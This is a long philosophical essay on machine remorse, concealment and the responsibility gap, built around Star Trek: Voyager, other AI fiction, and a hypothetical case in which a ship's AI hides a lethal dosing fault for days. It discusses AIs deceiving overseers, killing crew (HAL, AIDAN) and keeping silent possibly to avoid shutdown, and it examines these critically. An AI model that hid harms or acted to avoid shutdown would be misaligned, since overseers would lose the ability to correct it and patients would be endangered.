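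"Latent Image" (1999), an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, is about the Doctor, a ship's physician who is a computer program with a holographic body. *Latent Image* (DeCandido, 2021) recounts the plot. An alien boards a shuttle and shoots two young officers, Harry Kim and Ahni Jetal. Only one procedure can save them, and the Doctor has time to perform it once. He chooses Kim, who is his friend, and Jetal dies while he is operating. Afterwards he goes over the decision repeatedly until he breaks down in the mess hall, throwing fruit and ranting that everything in the universe, down to chicken soup, has been inevitable since the first atom burst.

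His behaviour offers more kinds of evidence than M-5's. He accuses himself, he stops being able to work, and he later volunteers to help the crew reprogram him. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* (Grech, Scerri and Zammit, 2017) quotes the speech in which he says that he had two patients with equal chances, that a doctor should stay objective, and that he picked the one he was closer to. It also mentions his look of grief when Jetal dies.

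Captain Kathryn Janeway, however, can explain the breakdown without mentioning grief. As Grech and colleagues report, she tells the Doctor that a feedback loop had developed between his ethical and cognitive subroutines, so that he kept having the same thoughts. Such a loop doesn't require feeling. A program with a rule to treat patients impartially and a learned preference for one of them could keep weighing the rule against the preference endlessly, much as the computer in Lem's "Ananke" kept checking its instruments. Grech and colleagues conclude that viewers never learn for certain whether the Doctor thinks or only imitates thinking. Robert Picardo, who played him, had no such doubts, and in TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes* he describes a character who tortures himself with guilt. But an actor needs a motive to play, so his description is better evidence of what the makers intended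 than of what a machine in that condition would feel.

It is also unclear what the Doctor has to be sorry for. The alien inflicted the wounds, and one of the two patients would have died whatever the Doctor did, though he speaks of having to choose which one to *kill*. He wronged Jetal only if friendship was a bad reason for choosing between equally urgent cases, and he may be wrong that friendship was his reason. Grech and colleagues give two reasons for the choice, Kim's friendship with the Doctor and Kim's place on the bridge crew. A reader commenting under DeCandido's review argues that Kim's importance to the ship would have justified the choice anyway, while DeCandido thinks the two ensigns mattered about equally. Another reader asks why nobody had given an emergency medical program a random tie-breaker. A random choice would have spared the Doctor any suspicion of favouritism, although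 one patient would still have died.

The best evidence for the Doctor is his concern for Janeway in the final scene. Two weeks after the crew restore his memory of Jetal, Janeway is sitting up with him, reading Dante, and falls asleep while he is talking about himself. He realises that she is exhausted and feverish and insists that she go to sickbay. The screenwriter, Joe Menosky, had planned for the Doctor to notice that she was asleep, pick up the book and read, but the producer Brannon Braga changed the scene. In Braga's version the Doctor attends to someone else's needs while he is distressed himself, which M-5 never did, although a medical program is designed to notice a fever.

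An inquiry on the passenger ship would face the same difficulty. If the supervising AI apologised on day 10, the apology would prove almost nothing, since a language model can write one on request. If it shut itself down as M-5 did, patients who depend on it might die. It would be more impressive if the AI searched its records for passengers who had survived a wrong dose and reported them, even though the list made its own delay look worse. A machine without feelings could do that too, but the passengers would benefit just as much. Whether the AI repairs the damage matters more to them than whether it feels remorse, though the bereaved families may want someone to be sorry.

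### Keeping the truth from the machine

"Latent Image" portrays remorse and is also one of several stories in which a group decides whether to reveal a harm. The stories differ in who decides and why.

| Work | Who makes the decision | Who has no say | Reason for silence | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Latent Image" | The captain, with the help of the crew | The Doctor | Mercy, and the ship's need for a working doctor | The Doctor finds out, and the captain changes her mind |
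| *Illuminae* | Senior officers | The refugees in their care | Fear of panic | A refugee uncovers the truth |
| *Aurora* | The survivors of a catastrophe | Their descendants | Peace, and mercy towards the children | The ship's AI tells the descendants |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | The Machines | All human beings | Human pride and happiness | An expert works out what they are probably doing |
| *The Hydrogen Sonata* | A group of Minds | Nearly everyone the truth concerns | The truth would disrupt a decision already made | The public never learns it |

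The crew in "Latent Image" hide the harm from the AI. After the Doctor's first breakdown, Janeway has his memories of the incident erased, along with every trace of Jetal. Kim, whose life the Doctor saved, and Tuvok, the security officer, help keep the secret. Eighteen months later, the Doctor finds signs in a scan of Kim's body of surgery that he himself performed. He suspects that an intruder is tampering with his memory. When he shows Janeway and Tuvok a recovered picture of the alien, they say they don't recognise it. Janeway asks him to switch himself off while she investigates, and then deletes his memories of the last two days. He catches her only because he had set a camera to take a picture every five seconds.

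Janeway's reasons have some merit. The Doctor was in distress that nobody could relieve, and a ship far from home had no other physician of his ability. But her solution went further than those reasons required. As another of DeCandido's readers points out, she could have told the Doctor that Jetal had died of her injuries and that the alien's weapon had damaged his program. This would also have been a lie, but he would still have remembered her. Erasing her from his memory also meant that Jetal's friends could no longer talk about her to the only doctor on board, a problem raised in the same discussion that Janeway seems to have overlooked.

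Seven of Nine, a crew member who is part human and part machine, persuades Janeway to reconsider. She had joined the ship after Jetal's death and knew nothing of the cover-up. Janeway defends the erasure by comparing the Doctor to a replicator, a machine that makes food and other objects, in need of repair. Seven replies that part of her is not so different from a replicator and asks, "Will you one day choose to abandon me as well?" (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*). Theme Ontology's *Latent Image story*, an entry in a database of themes in fiction, classifies the episode under informed consent in medicine. The label fits because Janeway had treated the Doctor without asking him, though he was capable of refusing.

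When Janeway tells the Doctor what happened, he breaks down again and she has to switch him off. This time, when she turns him back on, somebody always stays with him. According to TrekCore's *Latent Image Synopsis*, the crew hope that he will eventually forgive himself, and the episode ends before viewers find out whether he does. For at least two weeks the ship has a doctor who may be unfit to operate. DeCandido approves of Janeway's reversal because he thinks the Doctor has become a person, and a person with a psychological problem should have the chance to work through it. That argument does not apply if the Doctor is only a program, but there would still be a more practical objection to the erasure, because nobody had fixed the conflict that caused the breakdown and the next choice between two dying patients could cause another.

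A similar temptation could arise on the passenger ship. Suppose that after day 9 the AI started checking every order so many times that patients got their medicine late. The crew might want to get the AI working again by erasing its memory of the faulty unit. Doing that would destroy the best record of why the AI told nobody between days 2 and 5. The crew would also have a selfish reason to erase it, because the same record shows what they knew from day 5 on.

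### Keeping the truth from the public

In Amie Kaufman and Jay Kristoff's novel *Illuminae* (2015), refugees from an attack on a space colony flee in three ships, pursued by an enemy warship. A plague breaks out on one ship, the *Copernicus*. AIDAN, the AI that runs the battleship escorting them, calculates that the infection threatens the whole fleet, so it destroys the *Copernicus*, killing thousands of people. The senior officers switch AIDAN off and lie to the refugees about what happened, because they fear that people might panic or rebel when their survival depends on discipline.

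Fear of panic can be a good reason to delay an announcement or word it carefully, but the officers go further and conceal facts that the refugees need to protect themselves, including that the AI in charge of their defences has fired on its own side. As the enemy gets closer, the officers switch AIDAN back on because they can't fight without it. This may be the right decision, but the refugees can't object to a risk they don't know about, and AIDAN goes on to kill more people. A teenage hacker, Kady Grant, eventually uncovers the truth. Kaufman and Kristoff tell the story through a file of messages, transcripts and reports, mostly the kind of record that the officers wanted to keep secret.

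AIDAN has no part in inventing the lie and doesn't seem ashamed of what it did. It asks more than once, "Am I not merciful?" The humans hide the act because they can predict how other humans will react, which suggests they know at some level that the refugees would have a legitimate complaint. The crew of the passenger ship could have used the same excuse between days 5 and 9, since passengers who heard about the faulty unit might have refused all medicine, even medicine they needed to survive. That would have been a reason to tell each patient individually and offer an alternative, but not to let them take a dose that might kill them. The excuse would have been much weaker once the unit was off.

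The silence in Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015) is gentler, and nobody in power imposes it. Two starships set out for another sun on a voyage lasting several generations. Decades into the voyage, one broke apart, killing everyone aboard, and there was deadly conflict on the other. The survivors agreed to stop talking about these events and to let their children grow up without knowing that a second ship had existed, but the ship's AI kept the record.

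The people who made this agreement had suffered themselves and had a right to decide how to live with their own memories, but they had much less right to decide for people not yet born. More than a century and a half after the ship left Earth, their descendants find that the world they came to settle is deadly. Their quarrel over whether to stay or turn back becomes violent, and the AI then tells them what happened to the other ship. The news alone does not end the fighting, and the AI has to use its control over the ship to keep the two sides apart. Robinson suggests that the forgetting deprived these people of a warning, though they might well have fought even if they had known.

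The AI in *Aurora* had caused none of the deaths it was hiding, so it had no guilt of its own to hide. It kept quiet, respecting the wishes of people long dead, until silence seemed likely to lead to more deaths. This is a sensible limit on a promise of secrecy. By the same standard, the ship's AI in the dosing-unit case should have disobeyed any instruction to keep faults quiet once it knew, on day 2, that the next dose might kill someone.

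### When the machines decide what people may know

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in a future in which computers called the Machines manage the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the world's leader, is worried about small failures, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is behind schedule, and suspects that members of a movement opposed to the Machines are ignoring their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the Machines expect and allow for this disobedience, and deliberately produce the failures so that their opponents lose their jobs and influence. She says the law against harming a human being has become, for the Machines, a law against harming humanity, and that they protect themselves because humanity depends on them.

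When Byerley puts the problem to the Machines, they answer that the matter admits of no explanation. Calvin believes a true answer would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which the Machines must not do. Her reasoning implies that if distress counts as harm, a rule against all harm to people also gives a machine a reason to deceive them. The ship's AI might have kept silent between days 2 and 5 for this reason, if it treated the crew's alarm as a harm to avoid and gave too little weight to the danger from the unit.

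Byerley finds Calvin's theory horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because the Machines will prevent wars and economic disasters. Asimov lets her win the exchange, but she has no proof. A machine that refuses to explain itself looks the same from outside whether it is benevolent, hostile or broken. The people who lost their positions cannot appeal, because they do not know that anyone did anything to them. Calvin trusts the Machines because she is confident about the law built into them. Byerley's horror is easier to understand if one is less sure that the law would develop as Calvin describes.

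In Banks's *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), a group of Minds faces a more finely balanced question. The entire Gzilt people are days away from leaving the material universe together for another form of existence. Their holy book contains so many correct statements about science that they have long considered themselves special. Representatives of another civilisation then send a message, wanting to confess before the Gzilt leave that the book was a fabrication. A Gzilt politician has the messengers' ship destroyed and many more people killed to keep the secret. The Minds of several Culture ships confer at length and send an agent and a Gzilt musician, Vyr Cossont, to find a man old enough to remember the truth.

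The man's memories confirm that the book is a fake. The Minds decide not to tell the public, mainly because telling the Gzilt now could disrupt a decision that the whole people had reached over many years, with no obvious benefit. Cossont knows the secret, but the billions of Gzilt whose religion it concerns never get to decide whether it matters to them.

Banks makes it hard to say whether the Minds' silence is respectful or condescending. The Minds didn't write the book and have nothing to gain from hiding it, so they are more impartial than Asimov's Machines or the officers in *Illuminae*. They also made the effort to learn the truth before deciding to keep quiet. But leaving the universe is about as irreversible as a decision can be, and people facing such a decision have an unusually strong claim to the relevant facts. If even a few Gzilt would have stayed behind had they known, the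 Minds' silence harmed them, however kindly it was meant.

### Whether hiding a harm is worse than causing it

In all five stories, the people or machines who make the decision exclude those with the most at stake and give those people's own good as a reason. Readers should be suspicious of such reasons, particularly when silence also benefits whoever is deciding. Janeway gets a working doctor, the officers in *Illuminae* keep control of the fleet, and Asimov's Machines stay in power. The Minds gain nothing comparable, so their silence is the hardest to condemn. Somebody learns the truth in every story, because a secret that stayed completely hidden would give a writer no plot. The stories therefore cannot show how often concealment works.

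The concealment is worse than the original harm in some stories but not in others. It is clearly worse in "Latent Image", where an alien's attack forces the Doctor to choose and one patient would have died whatever he did. Janeway has alternatives both when she erases his memory and when she lies to him about it. In *Illuminae*, killing thousands of people is far worse than any lie about it, although the lie makes further killings easier. The catastrophe in *Aurora* is also worse than the forgetting, which begins as an act of kindness and becomes dangerous only when the descendants are about to repeat the violence.

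In "The Evitable Conflict" a few people lose their jobs and nobody dies. If Calvin is right about the Machines, the bigger loss is that people no longer know who governs them, so they can't object. The politician in *The Hydrogen Sonata* does more harm by protecting the secret of the fake holy book than the book itself seems to have done in all the time the Gzilt believed in it. The Minds' later silence kills nobody, so a reader can defend it without defending what he did.

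Separating two objections to concealment resolves much of the disagreement. The first is that people who don't know about a danger can't protect themselves from it. This applies to *Illuminae*, to *Aurora* once the fighting starts, and to the passengers between days 5 and 9. The second is that people have a claim to know what someone did to them, even when knowing can no longer protect them. The Doctor has such a claim because the memory Janeway erased was his. The Gzilt have one too, unless the Minds are right that it was too late for the truth to do them any good.

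On the passenger ship, the first objection is much weaker by day 10. The crew could therefore try to defend their silence as the Minds do, by arguing that the truth would now cause only distress. This defense is much harder for the crew to make, because they knew about the fault for four days and left the unit running, while the Minds had no part in the original deception. The crew's silence would also protect themselves as well as spare the passengers.

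## Arguments over whether a machine can be blamed

A crew can undoubtedly be to blame for keeping quiet. Blame for the second death in the dosing-unit case is harder to assign, because on day 4 only the supervising AI knew of the fault. It had known for two days and had neither stopped the unit nor warned anyone. A ship's doctor who did the same could expect to be prosecuted. Philosophers disagree about whether, when a machine takes the doctor's place, the blame falls on the machine, on someone else or on no one.

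### The responsibility gap

The modern debate began with a short article by a programmer who had turned to philosophy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Nobody who makes or operates a machine that learns can predict or check in detail what it will do.
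3. Human supervision often cannot restore control, because the machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast.
4. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

The first premise matches how people treat ordinary machines. Matthias points out that a maker who explains in an operating manual what a machine will do passes control, and responsibility with it, to the operator. The same rule applies to products that need no manual, such as candles. The manufacturer is to blame if a candle explodes, but a man who burns his house down with one is to blame himself.

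No manual can list everything that a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. A better programmer would not have removed such errors, because they are part of how the lift learns.

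Matthias's argument is weakest where it infers a lack of control from an inability to predict. The manufacturer could not predict which passenger the lift would strand, but it knew that the lift would strand somebody. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point, while many of his critics consider it the main one. His emphasis seems to have changed since. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

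It is also unclear why these cases are more than accidents. Matthias describes a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss. If learning machines only produce more losses like this one, the losses are a matter for insurers and pose no moral puzzle. A responsibility gap requires a harm that seems to call for blame, and showing that no human is responsible doesn't establish that there is such a harm.

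The death on day 4 fits the third premise in one respect, because the AI had information that the crew lacked. But speed was not an obstacle, since two days was long enough to walk to the medical bay and flip a switch. A simple alarm wired from the dosing unit to the bridge would have given the crew control. They lacked control partly because of how someone had designed the ship, and that design decision was predictable.

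### Sparrow's argument from punishment

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-piloted aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not misidentified them and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow holds that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can typically be held responsible for the deaths it causes, because the least we owe our enemies is that someone answers for killing them. He also holds that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

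Robert Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine can be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does, and rules out all three. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Once the weapon learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer accepts the risk of hitting the wrong target, as a gunner does, but a shell doesn't choose where it lands. The more the weapon really chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.

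Sparrow argues that a machine can be morally responsible only if we can conceive of punishing it, because to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of blame and therefore of punishment. Treatment counts as punishment only if its target suffers. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but for this to be punishment we would have to believe that it really suffered, and feel that we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow does not think machines will ever meet this condition. If one did, it would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would still mean a person's death.

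Sparrow acknowledges that he assumes a link between punishment and suffering, and much of his argument depends on it. Courts treat fines on companies as punishment, although a company feels nothing. Punishment also protects other people and marks an act as wrong. Retraining or scrapping a machine would protect people, and a public finding would mark the wrong. A machine without feelings still couldn't give people the satisfaction of seeing the wrongdoer suffer, but it is debatable how much anyone is owed that.

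Sparrow's reasons for clearing the officer are weaker. He claims that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, but a woman who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer made up his own mind. He also needs the machine to be autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not enough to bear it. He is aware of this, and compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real decisions without fully understanding them. But as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* observes, most people would blame the officer who armed the child. Sparrow could reply that the officer is to blame for using children but not for each killing that follows. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than he first claimed.

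Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to remove the unfairness through consent. Someone would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. An officer who signed such an agreement would have little reason to complain about being held to it. But agreeing to take the blame is different from having done wrong, so the dead soldiers' families would have someone to punish but would still have no culprit.

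By Sparrow's argument, the ship's AI is not to blame for the death on day 4 unless it can suffer. This is awkward for an inquiry, because investigators could learn from the logs what the AI knew, when it knew it and which orders it sent, but not whether it can suffer.

### The case for blaming a machine

#### HAL and the guilty mind

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) uses the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a test case. HAL, which believes the crew are endangering its mission, kills an astronaut and three hibernating crew members. Dennett begins with the legal idea of *mens rea*, or guilty mind. Under the definition he uses, a person has a guilty mind if they act with a certain purpose, with certain beliefs or negligently. This does not require guilty feelings, so a cold-blooded murderer is no less guilty, and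 *Star Trek*'s unemotional Spock could be convicted.

Dennett thinks that existing machines already have simple versions of purposes and beliefs. He argues that the chess computer Deep Blue deserved the credit for beating the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1996 game, because it found the winning moves and its programmers did not. It could not deserve blame, because nothing it could do on a chessboard was morally wrong. To be morally responsible, a machine would also need higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. It could then notice and criticise its own bad habits of thought. It would also need some understanding of human life, though only a little, since we blame many people who are very bad at imagining what others feel.

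Dennett is right that the law does not require murderers to feel guilt, and this answers anyone who makes remorse a condition of blame. It does not answer Sparrow's argument about punishment, because a murderer who feels no guilt can still suffer in prison. The legal test was also written for humans, so a court can consider only a defendant's purpose and beliefs and assume that he is the kind of being that can be guilty. When the defendant is a machine, that assumption is the point in dispute.

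The essay's discussion of excuses is more useful for judging the death on day 4. Dennett considers whether HAL was insane, brainwashed or under duress. His test for brainwashing is whether an agent can still respond to reasons and new evidence. The ship's AI told the crew about the fault on day 5, the day after the second death. If the death prompted the report, the AI could respond to evidence but did so too late. If a routine report was due that day anyway, the timing does not count in the AI's favour.

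Duress is a poor excuse for the AI's silence on day 4, even if it kept quiet because it expected the crew to shut it down. Dennett says that if he let someone die out of fear for his own life, "that is not murder", and the AI's silence would be a case of letting someone die. But the AI was in charge of the patients, and we expect more of a doctor than of a bystander. Shutting it down would also have been reversible. Dennett argues that HAL might not have understood that its own disconnection was reversible, in which case its trainers should have told it.

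#### Accountability without blame

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders offered a compromise in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", published in the same year as Matthias's article. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted and can change the rules by which it does so. If its actions can cause moral good or evil, it is a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. They call such an agent accountable, meaning it is the source of the good or evil, but not responsible, because they think praise and blame require mental states. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good even if it thinks it is playing a game. An accountable machine can be modified, disconnected or deleted.

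This is a sensible way to run an inquiry, because the investigators could treat the AI as the source of the failure on day 4 and decide what to do with it without first settling whether it has a mind. But Floridi and Sanders get this result largely from how they define "accountable". Their definition requires much less than that of Porter and colleagues, which includes falling short of a duty. Engineers already remove dangerous parts from machines without calling the parts moral agents, and it isn't obvious what the moral vocabulary adds. Calling the AI accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense doesn't establish whether anyone wronged the passenger, which her family would still want to know.

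#### Machines and companies

Christian List goes further in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) by comparing AI systems to companies. Many philosophers accept that a company can be to blame for what it does, in addition to the blame its employees bear. List's conditions for this are that the company can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls the choice. Consciousness is not among these conditions, so an AI system could also meet them, at least in principle. Anyone who wants to exempt it will have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't exempt companies.

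The ship's AI easily meets the conditions of information and control on day 4, as long as control means having a working stop command. It is less clear whether it meets the condition of moral judgement. A company gets its moral judgement from the people in it. Storrs-Fox says in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that the aircraft maker Boeing can grasp moral considerations through its members, much as it builds planes through them. An AI would have to supply its own moral judgement. A language model can produce the sentence "I ought to warn the crew", but List's condition also requires that such a judgement guide what the system does. The company analogy shows that the system as a whole need not be conscious, but it doesn't show that moral judgement is possible with no conscious being anywhere in the system.

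### The case against blaming a machine

In "Moral Zombies" (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable because they feel nothing. She treats them as a functional version of what philosophers call a "zombie", an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no inner experience. In her view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is. An algorithm can hold a ranked list of "values", but without feeling it can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

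Dennett's point about people with little empathy is a partial reply, since we do blame a man who has never managed to imagine a woman's point of view. But Véliz can answer that he has feelings of his own and has failed to use them. A person born unable to feel physical pain is not a counterexample either, since he can still feel grief and fear. Every moral agent we have met has both feelings and the ability to reason about right and wrong, so we cannot learn from ordinary cases which of the two makes blame appropriate. Véliz's argument depends on feelings being necessary, which List must deny, and neither can point to an uncontroversial example of an agent with only one of them.

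To see that it should stop the unit, the AI needed to know that a wrong dose could kill and that killing passengers is forbidden. It could know both without ever having felt pain. Véliz's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why the AI might not have *cared*. Charles and the Wonk disagree in *Service Model* about whether an agent that knows the rule and doesn't care is wicked or merely broken.

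Another objection is that blaming someone directly asks for a response, such as an explanation, an apology or better behaviour, and a machine cannot give one. An AI system that works in language can provide all of these, at least on the surface, and its operators could make sure that it behaved differently next time. Those who still find the exchange empty must think that the machine does not take in the criticism. They may well be right about current systems, but as an argument about machines in general, this assumes what it is meant to prove.

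*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do exactly the same job. If the person could still feel pain at the end, being made of silicon would not rule out feeling. The thought experiment makes it seem rash to flatly deny that a machine could feel, but it gives little support to the claim that an existing AI feels anything, because no one built the ship's AI as a cell-by-cell copy of a person.

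People can also blame someone without addressing them, as when they blame the dead. Even if there is no point in telling the AI that it did wrong, the families could still judge among themselves that it did. Their judgement would be false if the AI is not a moral agent, but not merely because telling the AI is pointless.

### Whether any blame is missing

Someone may be to blame for the death on day 4 even if the AI is not. The comparison with the driver who has epilepsy, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, suggests that the people who deploy a machine may be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the guilty person may be far from the scene. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a system does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A saboteur who damages someone else's car can be to blame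 for the crash although he wasn't driving, and engineers who were careless about a self-driving car can be to blame in the same indirect way.

In the ship case, this reply directs attention to whoever put one AI in sole charge of the medicines. Whether that person was negligent depends on whether anyone should have foreseen that an AI would detect a fault and say nothing for three days. In 2004 this might have seemed far-fetched. Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so a responsibility gap that depends on harms being hard to foresee should shrink over time, though it may never close.

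Charging the designer with negligence may also assign too little blame. A designer who forgot to install a second alarm was careless, but a doctor who knew for two days that the unit might kill someone and kept it running would have done something much worse. If the AI takes the doctor's place and only the designer is to blame, some of the blame seems to be left unassigned. List has this worry, and denies that the responsibility of the humans involved will always add up to what we would have assigned to a human who did what the AI did.

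Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this comparison is a mistake, and they find it in Sparrow too. They argue that if the machine is not a moral agent, we should compare it with a young child, not an adult. A toddler who gives her brother the wrong pills has done nothing blameworthy, and nobody looks for the guilt an adult would have had. This argument is persuasive if the machine really lacks moral agency, but it can't settle whether the machine does, because someone who already believes that the AI can make moral judgements will reject the comparison with a toddler.

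#### Whether the idea of a gap makes sense

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue, more ambitiously, that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So it must be possible to assign the blame, and there is no gap.

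The argument produces a contradiction only if machines can't be blamed, which the paper assumes for most of its length. Its definition is that no *human* can be blamed, and its conclusion is only that *someone or something* can. If the AI is a moral agent, both can be true, because the blame belongs to the AI. The principle that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible is also open to question. A bankrupt man still owes his creditors money that he cannot pay, and perhaps a dead passenger's family can have a claim to an apology that nobody can give.

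Their positive proposal does not depend on this argument. They think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when the control a system has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that isn't a moral agent can still behave as if it had this ability, and its enablers have a duty to make sure it does. The enablers can do this by giving people meaningful control over the machine, engineering it to be safe or restricting where it operates.

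This describes the AI between days 2 and 5 well. It could stop the unit, but it did not respond to the danger as a system in charge of patients should. The diagnosis also identifies what the shipping company should fix, whatever the AI turns out to be. It is less helpful about blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap exists when a system exposes people to an unacceptable risk, and that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risks. If nobody could have foreseen the AI's silence, the death on day 4 would be blameless, and the risk that led to it would count as acceptable. Yet the company would surely want to correct the AI at once. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would do better to judge the risk by how much harm it threatens rather than by blame.

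#### Too many people to hold responsible

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener sees the problem as too many people being responsible when an AI system does harm, rather than too few, as most philosophers think. He means responsibility as answerability, the obligation to explain oneself to those one has harmed. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if they were not at fault. For example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck may have met every reasonable standard, but he would insult the parents if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. He should at least explain what happened and assure them that he took care.

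Kiener then applies this to machines. Carol writes software for a self-driving car that speeds up when the road looks clear, and sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and Carol and Dan each owe the victims an answer. So do testers, regulators and consultants who contributed. Each person's responsibility in this sense doesn't shrink as more people share it. The difficulty is practical, since no one can hold all these people to account and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few.

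Kiener's account resembles Duff's view that a driver must explain himself after a blameless accident, and it is at least as plausible. It applies less clearly to day 4. The crew had a duty to protect the passengers, but their part in the death was a failure to act, and Kiener leaves failures to act aside. If his account also covers such failures, the crew need only say that the AI had not told them. The designers and the shipping company would have more to explain.

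An obvious objection is that none of these answers amounts to blame. Kiener replies that if everyone involved gave an honest explanation, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless the explanations revealed a fault. This works well for the lorry driver. In the ship case, however, the explanations do reveal a fault, because the AI system had information about the danger and let the unit run. Even if twenty blameless engineers each explained themselves, the family could still reasonably ask about the one participant that was to blame, or would have been if it were a person. Kiener has shown that people would owe the family a great deal, but not that nothing else is missing.

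Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, thinks the puzzle is an old one. It is either the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what, or a case in which the AI is part of a collective that is itself responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a standard example of many hands. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, because a crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the ship's design made things worse. Several people were to blame, and it was difficult to work out each one's share. The death on day 4 looks different because a single system had all the relevant information. If that system cannot be blamed, adding up the small failings of the people around it will not produce an agent who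 had that information.

### Mixed groups and legal persons

An AI in charge of a medical bay works alongside people in an organisation, so the blame might belong to the organisation as a whole. Storrs-Fox calls groups with human and AI members "mixed groups". His starting example is the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many individuals made mistakes, but each person's share may have been small, and he thinks only the state was fully culpable. Future organisations will give some of these roles to AI agents, which he assumes do not understand morality. The human members can still provide that understanding for the group. But he argues that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, so people must have had a suitable part in it.

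By this test, the ship's organisation could be to blame for the death on day 8, when the crew knew about the fault and could discuss what to do. It is much less likely to be blameworthy for continuing the treatment on day 4, because the only member that knew of the danger was the one without moral understanding. A company could therefore make itself blameless for its worst decisions by keeping its employees out of them. Storrs-Fox recognises this danger and urges regulators to require people in the right places. Indirect blame offers a further remedy, since managers who arrange an organisation so that no human can object to a decision are to blame for the arrangement, though not for the death itself.

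Legal personhood offers a way to hold an AI system to account without deciding whether it understands anything. Matthias later moved in this direction in *From coder to creator* (2009), which proposes five criteria for purely legal responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. An AI could have the duty to pay for damage without having the right to vote, and nobody would need to prove that it was conscious. The paper proposes this approach mainly for agents without an owner, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner dies.

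Leibo and colleagues' best precedent is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for harm it has done. The rule exists because ships do a lot of damage and their owners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies, not because anyone thinks the ship is guilty. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

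On this view, what an AI *really* is makes no practical difference, and social agreement creates moral persons just as it creates legal ones. Someone who thinks that blame can be mistaken will not accept this. Even if a community agreed to treat the dosing unit as a person, it would still be absurd to resent the unit. The proposal is much stronger as a theory of liability, which doesn't require blame, but it offers little to the passenger's family. They can sue the owner of the ship's AI, and the AI presumably has no money of its own. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owners because the ship is valuable and they want it back. Arresting the AI would put pressure on the shipping company in the same way, and the company would have to pay the compensation in any case.

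## When a supervisor answers for what a subordinate does

Whether or not a machine can be blamed, four legal doctrines that hold one agent responsible for another's actions are relevant to the dosing-unit case. Command responsibility applies to superiors whose subordinates commit crimes. Employer liability makes a business pay for wrongs its staff commit at work. The law of subagency covers an agent who passes part of a job to someone else. Complicity by omission covers people who let another's wrong go ahead despite having a duty to stop it.

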